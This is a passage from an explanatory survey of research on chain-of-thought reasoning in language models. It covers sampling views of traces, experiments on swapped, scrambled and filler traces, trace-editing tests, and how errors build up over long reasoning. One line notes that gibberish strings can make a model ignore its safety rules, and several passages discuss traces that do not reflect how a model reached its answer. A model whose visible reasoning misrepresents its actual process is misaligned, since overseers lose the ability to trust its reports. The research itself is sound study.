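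Reweighting can also correct a vote. On the question where the correct answer had 40% and a wrong one 45%, training with β = 0.5 would change these to 83% and 13%, and more votes would then help. But a solution with a probability of one in a million would rise to only about seven in a million, and one with zero probability would stay at zero.

The formula describes an ideal endpoint that real training may not reach. A network uses the same weights for every question, so it can't adjust each distribution separately. In practice, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model. We therefore can't use the formula to determine whether real reward training gives models new solutions.

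Zhou and colleagues used the same framework to analyze reward training without the penalty. They found that each update moves the model's traces toward the posterior, but multiplies the step by the model's current accuracy on the question. Relative to training that maximizes log P(y | x), this gives a question the model gets right 10% of the time one-ninth the weight of one it gets right 90% of the time. But easy questions don't necessarily dominate the training, because the model has less left to learn from them.

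### Whether this is only a redescription

One could object that calling reasoning "sampling" explains nothing, because anything with a random output defines a distribution. People who guess the number of sweets in a jar also draw from a distribution over guesses, but that doesn't explain how they guess. Likewise, the formula for P(z, y | x) is true of every language model that writes a trace, even if the trace is nonsense, so no experiment could contradict it.

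The objection is correct about the formula, but the description has led to methods that can be tested and can fail. Voting is one of them, and the tests described above show when it works and when it doesn't. In their analysis, Zhou and colleagues found a bias in existing training methods that they say nobody had recognized, and their own method scored better on benchmarks.

Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, applied the same idea to questions about images. They trained a model to sample from the posterior over traces, then ranked candidate answers by an estimate of their total probability. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved on its base model by 6.6% and beat a standard form of reward training by 10.6%. The ranking divides each solution's probability by its length, so it isn't exactly the sum over traces.

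If reasoning is sampling from a distribution over solutions, a model that reuses a single trace should also find fewer different answers. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a tiny model that reasons in hidden vectors. When the model drew a new hidden trace for each attempt, it found a correct answer to 43.4% of MATH-500 problems within 512 attempts, compared with at most 38.0% for methods that reused one trace. Its accuracy on a single attempt was only 1.5%, so the advantage came from more varied answers rather than more reliable ones.

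These methods work because of facts about the distribution that the description doesn't include. Voting, for example, works only if wrong answers are more scattered than correct ones, and only an account of how models compute their steps could explain why they often are. In this description, a trace is also only something that makes some answers more likely than others, so the description applies equally well to sound reasoning and to text whose meaning plays no part in how the model reaches its answer.

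## Whether the content of the steps matters

Some researchers agree that models do better when they write something before answering, but doubt that the meaning of the text explains why. When a model writes that 8 of the juggler's balls are golf balls and then answers 4, these researchers think it is a mistake to assume that the model used that statement to find the answer.

Their doubt bears on three separate claims about a trace:

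- Its tokens carry values, such as the 8, that the model uses later.
- Its sentences mean to the model what they mean to a person, so each one affects the answer in the way its meaning implies.
- Its length helps regardless of content, because every extra token gives the network another position to compute in.

All of these could be true of the same trace, but evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

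### The case against reading traces as thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that people should stop calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". They treat it as beyond dispute that the tokens improve accuracy, but they object to treating a trace as an explanation of the answer, which they think gives users false confidence. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, people who saw a trace became more likely to accept the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

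Kambhampati and colleagues base their main argument on how reasoning models learn. Reward training usually checks only the final answer, so a sound derivation and a muddled one earn the same reward if both end in the right answer. The training therefore doesn't guarantee a valid trace. A base model's traces may resemble human working only because the model learned from human writing, and Kambhampati and colleagues think further reward training might gradually remove that resemblance.

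Kambhampati and colleagues also question two features often taken as signs of thought, long traces and "aha moments". A network trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces when given an empty grid to cross, and in many cases it ran out of space. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in R1, when the model wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had realized something. They reply that the next forward pass differs from the previous one only in having one extra token to read. This is true, but it is equally true of the 8 in the juggler example, which makes a large difference to the answer, so one has to test whether a particular token matters.

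As an alternative, they suggest that a trace works like extra text in a prompt. For some added text a,

P(correct | x, a) > P(correct | x)

and training teaches the model to write such text for itself. The text need not be readable. Strings of gibberish can get a model to ignore its safety rules, for example. Kambhampati and colleagues call this idea speculative, and the inequality doesn't explain why some additions work and others don't. A correct intermediate result is also an addition that raises the probability, so the idea is compatible with traces whose content matters.

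Rewarding correct answers in training doesn't guarantee valid traces, but valid traces may still be common. As the juggler example showed, the reward also favors correct steps if they make correct answers more likely. We need experiments to find out whether they do.

### Training on another maze's trace

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trace has to fit its problem in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training text gave a log from A*, a standard search algorithm, before each path. The log recorded each cell the algorithm considered, its distance from the start, and an estimate of the remaining distance. A program could replay any log a network wrote and reject it if it contained an illegal operation, such as entering a wall.

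The researchers then shuffled the logs among the mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but came with a log from an unrelated maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each network solved after training on 500,000 examples.

| Training mazes | Text before the path | Branching mazes | Long corridors | Caves with loops | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
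| Branching | The right log | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Branching | Another maze's log | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | The right log | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Another maze's log | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Networks trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, yet they did about as well as networks trained on the right logs, and sometimes much better. They also did far better than the network that wrote only the path. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which had already learned from ordinary text.

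This is strong evidence that a log can help even when it describes the wrong maze. It is less clear why the swapped logs helped. They gave the network thousands of extra positions to compute in, and also much more text to learn from during training, including many lines about cells and distances. The path-only network had neither advantage. Training a network with equally long rows of dots in place of the logs would separate the two explanations.

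Training on the right logs may also have caused some errors, because a network that relies on its log inherits any mistake in it. A network trained on swapped logs gains nothing by relying on them. This would fit a result from a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes, where accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only some of the logs but recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Logs that are only sometimes right may be harder for a network to use than logs that are always right or always irrelevant.

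They also tested the argument about reward training directly, by rewarding the networks for correct paths on 10,000 new mazes and ignoring the logs. On mazes with random walls, the network that had trained on the right logs improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid logs among its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On branching mazes, though, the share of valid logs stayed at about 98% as accuracy rose. So rewarding only the answer can make valid traces less common, but doesn't always.

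### Where the right trace becomes necessary

A later study, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), produced a different result using computer-generated word problems about quantities such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in a manatee. A program builds each problem, so it can control how many operations the solution takes and check whether every step uses the right quantities. Kambhampati is an author of this study, the maze study and the position paper, so the contrast doesn't come from a rival group.

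The researchers trained networks with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 23 operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All arithmetic is modulo 23, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so a network that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Training text before the answer | 4 operations | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
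|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Valid steps, first 30% of sentences scrambled | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Nothing | 100.0 | 94.4 | 58.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Another problem's steps | 100.0 | 82.3 | 36.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

A network can answer a problem with four operations immediately, so what it writes first makes no difference. On problems with 15 operations, valid steps raise accuracy by 74 points over writing nothing, and swapped steps don't help. Within the training range, the network that wrote nothing answered 88% of problems correctly, and the network with swapped steps answered 82%. Puduppully and colleagues emphasize the 82%, but it reflects how many of those problems were short enough to solve without steps.

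Swapped traces worked for mazes but failed on the harder word problems. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout within a grid of fixed size, while the harder word problems required more operations in sequence. This fits the theory of serial depth, since an irrelevant trace supplies only extra positions. So the maze result doesn't generalize to problems too long for a single forward pass, where steps matter most.

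In the scrambled traces, the researchers put the tokens of the opening sentences in random order and left the remaining sentences intact. A person could not read the opening, but it still contained the names and numbers. On problems with 15 operations, the network that learned to write such traces was right 75% of the time, three times as often as the network that wrote no trace. When the researchers scrambled only the first 10% of sentences, accuracy matched that of valid traces at every difficulty. The results suggest that a trace can be useful without being readable if it contains the values, although scrambling more of it progressively lowered accuracy.

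### Correct answers after invalid steps

Even the network trained only on valid steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still answered correctly. Invalid steps preceded 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of valid steps when the problem is harder than those the network trained on.

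Some of these failures are milder than "invalid" suggests. Suppose each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. If the trace adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands, the sum is right, but the checker rejects the step because it used the wrong quantity. Of the 750 correct answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 353 could still be derived from the written numbers. In 234 of these, a wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, and in the other 119, the network later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Most of the remaining traces were too garbled for the checker to parse.

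Validity and accuracy are closely linked in the same data. At 23 operations, the network was right 94% of the time after a valid trace and 32% after an invalid one. This doesn't prove that the valid trace caused the right answer, since an easier problem might produce both. But it would be odd to conclude from the 31.6% that the steps don't matter.

A trace can still mislead readers about how a network works. In an earlier study of these problems, researchers found that networks computed only the quantities a question needed, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a set of problems with more irrelevant facts it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the unnecessary steps led toward the quantity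 in the original question. The networks had partly learned to compute toward the quantity at the end of the chain, which the training questions always asked about.

Networks trained on traces that included every quantity in the problem, needed or not, did better on the hardest problems. At 23 operations, two of them scored 67% and 69%, while two networks trained on the shortest valid traces scored 47% and 58%. The networks trained on the fuller traces did worse at 15 operations, so the comparison doesn't favor padding in general. But it does show that the steps that look most purposeful to a reader aren't always the most useful for the network.

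### Dots and counting

Replacing the trace with filler tokens tests more directly whether length alone helps, and the early results were negative. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant rows of dots as long as its own traces. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and it fell slightly on some. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, another early study, found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Wei and colleagues had also found no benefit when they ran a row-of-dots control on LaMDA.

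Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), showed that the failure was not inherent to transformers. They trained small networks on tasks such as 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to a target such as zero. A network can check the combinations independently, so it can use different positions to check different combinations at the same time. Networks that wrote dots did nearly as well as networks that wrote out the checks, but only when they had learned from written steps that could run in parallel. Training on ordinary serial steps did not teach them to use the dots.

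Recent large models can benefit from filler without any such training. Greenblatt found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics when it had to answer at once. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt tested questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

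The benefit of filler varies a lot between models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with ten worked examples in the prompt and a count from 1 to 100 before each answer. On arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 51.0% to 61.7%. DeepSeek V3.2 did not improve on that task, but improved from 70.6% to 77.9% on multiplying four-digit numbers. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B did not clearly benefit on either task. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't write the filler into its replies and warn that this may have biased the result.

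Filler can also work as a cue about how to respond. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, including digits of pi and lists of animals. On multiplication, the kinds that lowered accuracy most without worked examples raised it most with ten examples. For a larger Qwen model, lists of animals or colors lowered accuracy to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers. So a change in accuracy after adding filler doesn't by itself show that the network used the extra positions to calculate.

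### What the network does with the extra positions

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to solve short chains of equations, such as "if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" To answer 164, the model must find that da is 81. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When the task was to recall two facts and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Filler did not help when it came before the question, where the network could not yet have used it to work on the problem.

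The researchers examined the model's internal state at each filler position to see which number it would most readily have produced. In the two-fact task, the first fact appeared early in the row of dots, the second fact later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts usually appeared but the sum did not. The positions where the answer forms also attended less to the question and more to the dots, which themselves attended to the question.

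A network can contain a number without using it, so Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model used this one. They took pairs of questions that differed in only one fact and copied the network's internal results at the dots from one run into the other. The answer that matched the copied results rose from about 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases. The stored results therefore carry information, even though the dots carry none as text. In the two-fact task, copying only the 12 positions where a fact was visible had 93% of the effect of copying the whole row.

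Unlike written steps, filler dots seem to give a single forward pass more room to compute, as the theory would suggest. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at a single position. With filler, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across many positions. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared just before the token that stated it.

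Brauer and colleagues found that accuracy leveled off as they added more filler tokens and declined at very long lengths. Baherwani and colleagues describe the benefit of filler as small compared with that of written steps on the same problems. Some of that benefit doesn't come from calculation. In one test with Qwen3-235B, filler still improved multiplication when the researchers blocked the filler positions from receiving any information from earlier in the text, including the question. The filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

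Extra positions alone therefore help some recent models, which the 2023 experiments could not have shown. But extra positions don't explain most of the benefit of chain of thought on problems that need many successive results.

### Changing a trace while the model uses it

Training experiments show what a network can learn to do with unusual traces. Researchers can find out what an existing model does with an ordinary trace by editing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

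Lanham and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence and asked for the answer. Separately, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Right without steps | Right with steps | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
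|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 71 | 66 | 12 | 23 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

One algebra question states that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the population own at least four. In its original trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, found that this was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead. The model clearly used the altered number, even though the question still gave the correct one.

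The test could not have found much effect on the easy science questions, which are often cited as cases where the trace does not affect the answer. The model was right 96% of the time with or without steps, so its final answers could differ on at most about 8% of the questions. Also, when a mistake in the trace leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the trace or corrected the error as it continued. A changed answer shows that the trace had an effect, but not that it helped. On the logic test, cutting the trace changed many answers, but steps raised accuracy by only one point.

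Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) ran a more precise test in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write out long multiplication and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They then replaced one intermediate number with a random one, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish. Because both tasks follow fixed rules, they could calculate what answer the altered number should produce.

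Zhu and colleagues altered a step while a model was multiplying 8493 by 7. The model started with 3 × 7 = 21, so it wrote 1 and carried 2. They changed the carried 2 to a 4, which makes the next step 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65 and the final product 59,471. The model wrote 59,471. It had used the altered number as a program uses a stored variable, although the question alone implied 59,451.

The model sometimes failed to follow the altered number, and it failed significantly more often in multiplication than in the grid task. Most often it failed by taking a shortcut, such as copying the other number when multiplying by 1 and ignoring the carried digits it had just written. The same trace can therefore contain some values that the model uses and others that it writes but does not use.

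This is the clearest evidence that traces carry usable values, and it directly counters the claim that any link between the trace and the answer may be spurious. However, it comes from a small model trained on exactly these procedures. Lanham and colleagues tested a general assistant, but one from 2023. Neither set of results shows how often a current reasoning model depends on a given line in a trace of several thousand tokens.

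### Using a trace without reading it as people do

A model could use the values in a trace without treating its sentences as a person would. Zhu and colleagues removed all the words, such as "carry" and "digit", from the multiplication traces, leaving only numbers and symbols. The result was hard to read, but models trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the full text.

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, went further and replaced the trace with new tokens that had no meaning when training began. In the first stage of training, the model could use a written solution when processing the new tokens, but it could use only the question and those tokens when answering, so any useful information from the solution had to pass through them. The researchers then trained the model to produce the tokens from the question alone and finished with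 reward training. The resulting model performed as well as one using ordinary written traces on tests that included MATH-500, with up to 11.6 times fewer tokens.

Unlike dots, these tokens can carry information from one forward pass to the next, because the model selects them for each question. The experiment shows that a trace can help a model answer correctly even if it means nothing to a person. It doesn't show that ordinary traces work this way, since the researchers had to build a special training process to get the result.

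There is some evidence that ordinary traces don't rely on a hidden code. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of a trace and continue from the new version, and accuracy stayed about the same. If the useful information had been in the exact words or punctuation, rewording should have lowered accuracy. Weaker models can also continue from a stronger model's partial trace, which would be difficult if each model wrote in its own code.

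But rewording the steps is a fairly weak test of whether a model uses their meaning. A paraphrase keeps the numbers and names, so a model that used only these would also pass. In the word problems, a step that adds manatees instead of salivary glands misstates the problem, yet it supplies the right value and leads to the right answer.

The evidence for usable values is therefore much better than the evidence for shared meaning. Kambhampati and colleagues are right that a readable trace does not establish how the model reached its answer, even when the answer is correct. The maze results and the invalid traces on hard word problems both support this. Their evidence against the idea that content matters is weaker, because swapped traces stopped working as soon as the problems needed many operations in sequence.

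### A test for current reasoning models

To separate the three claims, researchers could give a reasoning model edited versions of its own traces on questions it almost never gets right without steps. They would have to choose the questions for each model, because some recent models can do a lot in a single pass. GPT-5.5, for example, got 99.8% on the nested arithmetic with no steps or filler.

The researchers would cut each trace just before the final answer, make one kind of change throughout, and force the model to answer at once so that it couldn't repair the damage. Suppose a puzzle has led the model to conclude that Ben is older than Ana, and that there are 12 people in the room. The claims then predict different results:

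| Change to the trace | Only the number of positions matters | The trace carries values | Its sentences also mean what they mean to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with filler of equal length | Still right | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |
| Change every 12 to 15 | No change | Answer that follows from 15 | Answer that follows from 15 |
| Reword it and keep every value | No change | No change | No change |
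| Write "Ana is older than Ben" instead | No change | No predictable change | Answer that follows if Ana is older |

The last row matters most for the dispute over thoughts. The altered sentence contains the same words in a different order, so a model that only collects names and numbers from its trace would not be expected to change its answer in the right direction. The researchers should alter conclusions that the model had to work out, because if the question stated who was older, the model could take that fact from the question instead of the trace. They would also need to test many such sentences from each trace, since a model may use some and ignore others, as the multiplication model did with its carried digits.

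Outside researchers could run this test only on open models. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the actual intermediate tokens of their leading models, so the developers would have to test the systems that people use most.

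## Whether errors build up or get corrected

A model that uses the values in its trace also uses any that are wrong. When Zhu and colleagues changed one carried digit in a multiplication, the model did the remaining steps correctly but got the wrong product. Such an error can occur at each step, so one might expect traces with hundreds of steps to fail more often than not.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, made this argument at a debate in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model is one that feeds each token it writes back into its input. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e and that the model never repairs a mistake. Then n steps are all right with probability

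(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

The argument applies even when the steps are easy. Better training lowers the error rate e, but any fixed rate above zero makes a long enough answer almost certainly wrong. The model also can't delete a token, so a mistake stays in its input. A model that learned from other people's text has had little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Researchers have called this problem exposure bias since at least 2015, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

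This is consistent with the rule that a model's average potential stays level. In the 100-step example, the potential is 37% at the start. After 50 steps, 61% of traces are still correct, and each of those has a 61% chance of finishing correctly, so the average across all traces is still 37%.

### How accuracy per step limits length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. Let p = 1 − e be the accuracy per step. To find the task length at which the model succeeds with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

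n × ln p = ln s, so n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the length. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a test of single steps but extends that length from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion from the same formula that task length can grow exponentially while scores on short tests barely move.

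If a model gets half of its 10,000-token traces right, the formula implies that e is only about seven fatal errors per 100,000 tokens. Models surely write more wrong or useless tokens than that, so most of those tokens can't be fatal.

### What a small chance of repair changes

A trace counts as correct if it ends in the right answer, even if it includes a wrong step that the model then points out and corrects. Bachmann and colleagues found tangents in correct traces, which shows that models can recover from them.

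Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability 0.1. If a is the current chance of being on track, the chance after the next step is

0.99 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a)

This levels off at 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.91, where errors and repairs balance. In the last column of the table, one error in 20 is permanent.

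| Steps | No repair | Repair | Repair, but one error in 20 is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | almost 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

If the model can repair every error, the length of its reasoning soon stops affecting reliability, which then depends only on how the repair rate compares with the error rate. But if even a few errors are permanent, reliability again falls exponentially with length, though more slowly. So LeCun's formula is right about errors that the model never repairs, and the dispute is about how common those are.

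The example also assumes that a mistake doesn't make further mistakes more likely. For some models that is false.

### The running-sum experiments

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and write only the new total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

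All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would be enough to bring the chance down to about 50%. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, so the models were making new errors more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

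The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of a total.

The conversation's growing length could explain the decline, since models often do worse with longer inputs. To separate length from error, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the first turn, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

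Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length. With a correct history, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100. They still got worse as the share of planted errors rose, which is the clearest case of a model's own output making it less accurate. The decline makes sense for a network trained to predict text, because a history full of wrong totals is evidence that the next total will be wrong too, and larger models are better at picking up patterns in their input.

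Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reward training may lead a model to produce the right answer instead of continuing a pattern, or that the model may work out each turn afresh because the software removes earlier thinking from the conversation. The traces did not refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

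Chain of thought alone did not stop Gemma3 models, which are not reasoning models, from self-conditioning when the planted errors came with matching incorrect steps. The result for thinking models may not apply to work on a single hard problem. The planted mistakes were in earlier answers, whereas a model working on one problem makes its mistakes earlier in the same trace, where it can still read them.

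In another test, the researchers named many words at once and measured the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Models that had to answer directly, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could not get beyond six words, while thinking models did far better. The last column below applies the formula for n to these results.

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
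|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The implied error rates count only errors that survived into the final total, so they already account for any that the model corrected along the way. Adding a list of numbers can in principle be done in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues also had models multiply chains of small matrices, which is believed to need serial work. Without written steps, no model could multiply even two matrices, and thinking again helped substantially.

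### Mistakes that persist without multiplying

A wrong value can make every later value wrong even if the model makes no further errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, process a ledger of 400 records and write a running count beside each. Without intervention, the model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, so steps this easy need not have a noticeable error rate.

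Then Serval raised one count by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting up from the wrong number, although its input contained the records it needed for a recount. When a program stated the correct count before each message, all 20 runs were right again within two steps.

More recent models carry mistakes forward too. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorted model failures on long data-analysis tasks. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% of the failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The largest group were steps that were correct in themselves but relied on a wrong earlier result. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the models failed.

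Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They judged that about 20% of failures on one test, 33% on another and 48% on the third resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating a search that had already failed. This judgment is subjective, since an agent might also repeat a bad plan because it has no better one.

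### Whether only a few steps are decisive

The formula treats every step as equally risky. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive, and that the others become easier to predict as the text grows. They replace the single error rate with two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of decisive tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 are decisive and each has a 1% error rate, the chance of success is about 40%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate.

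But a fixed share of decisive tokens only delays the decline. With 900 decisive tokens out of 10,000, the chance is back down to about 0.01%. The argument therefore holds only if k grows more slowly than the length of the text or stops growing, which is offered as a hypothesis. In a running sum, though, every number matters, so k grows in step with n. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation", and nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. One of their main figures, 9%, is the share of tokens in ordinary text that depend on distant context, not the share that decide whether an answer is right.

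There is better evidence that some steps are riskier than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a puzzle in which two equal groups of checkers must swap places on a line, along with the strategy for solving it. They asked for each move separately and showed only the current position, so no earlier mistake could influence the model. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers on each side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15. Different models failed on largely different moves, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come only from the puzzle.

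A single move like this ruins a solution, and majority voting doesn't help, because most of the votes go to the same wrong move. With 13 checkers on each side, a solution takes 195 moves, and o4-mini never completed one, with or without voting.

Pushkin and Abbé then had the model write out eight moves in advance when sampled moves disagreed, and took a vote across overlapping sequences. Success rose from zero to 76%, and for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers a side, from zero to 80%. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and a model that has written those moves can detect the contradiction and revise. Showing a model only the current position prevents earlier mistakes from affecting it, but also removes the evidence it needs to correct new ones.

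Their data suggests that a model's own output can also help. When GPT-5.2 got the first of the eight moves right, it usually got the rest right too. This may be partly because easy positions probably tend to come one after another.

### Whether a model can check its own work

Telling a model to check its own work without giving it outside information does not reliably improve its reasoning, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running sum by telling models to recheck the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved because they often failed at the check, sometimes by making arithmetic mistakes as they recalculated. Deleting old turns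 from the conversation worked better, but this is only possible when the task doesn't depend on them.

The newer evidence is more favorable. In both the checkers results and the traces that went off on a tangent but still reached the right answer, a model corrected itself without outside feedback. The traces don't show how often models recover, however, because Bachmann and colleagues kept only the ones that ended correctly.

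Models may also contain a usable signal that a step is wrong. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of older LLaMA models as the models processed right and wrong steps. The best classifiers told the two apart with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy may be lower in real use, because the right steps came from the dataset's own solutions and GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones, so the classifiers could partly be recognizing who wrote each step.

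Even if the signal really were right 85% of the time for both correct and wrong steps, most of the steps it flagged would be false alarms. If 10 steps in 1,000 were wrong, it would flag 8 or 9 of them, along with about 149 correct ones. A model that treated every flagged step as wrong would do more harm than good.

Suppose instead that the model works out each flagged step again and gets 99% of them right. It then repairs about 8 errors, introduces 1 or 2 new ones, and ends with about 3 wrong steps instead of 10. This works only if the second attempt is independent of the first, because a model that consistently makes the same mistake on a step will make it again.

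### Checks from outside

An outside check avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't miss the same errors the model does. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time. Without repair, it completes the task about three times in 100,000 attempts. If a program rejects every wrong step and the model retries until one passes, an error leads to another try instead of a wrong answer, and the model finishes the task in about 111 single-step tries.

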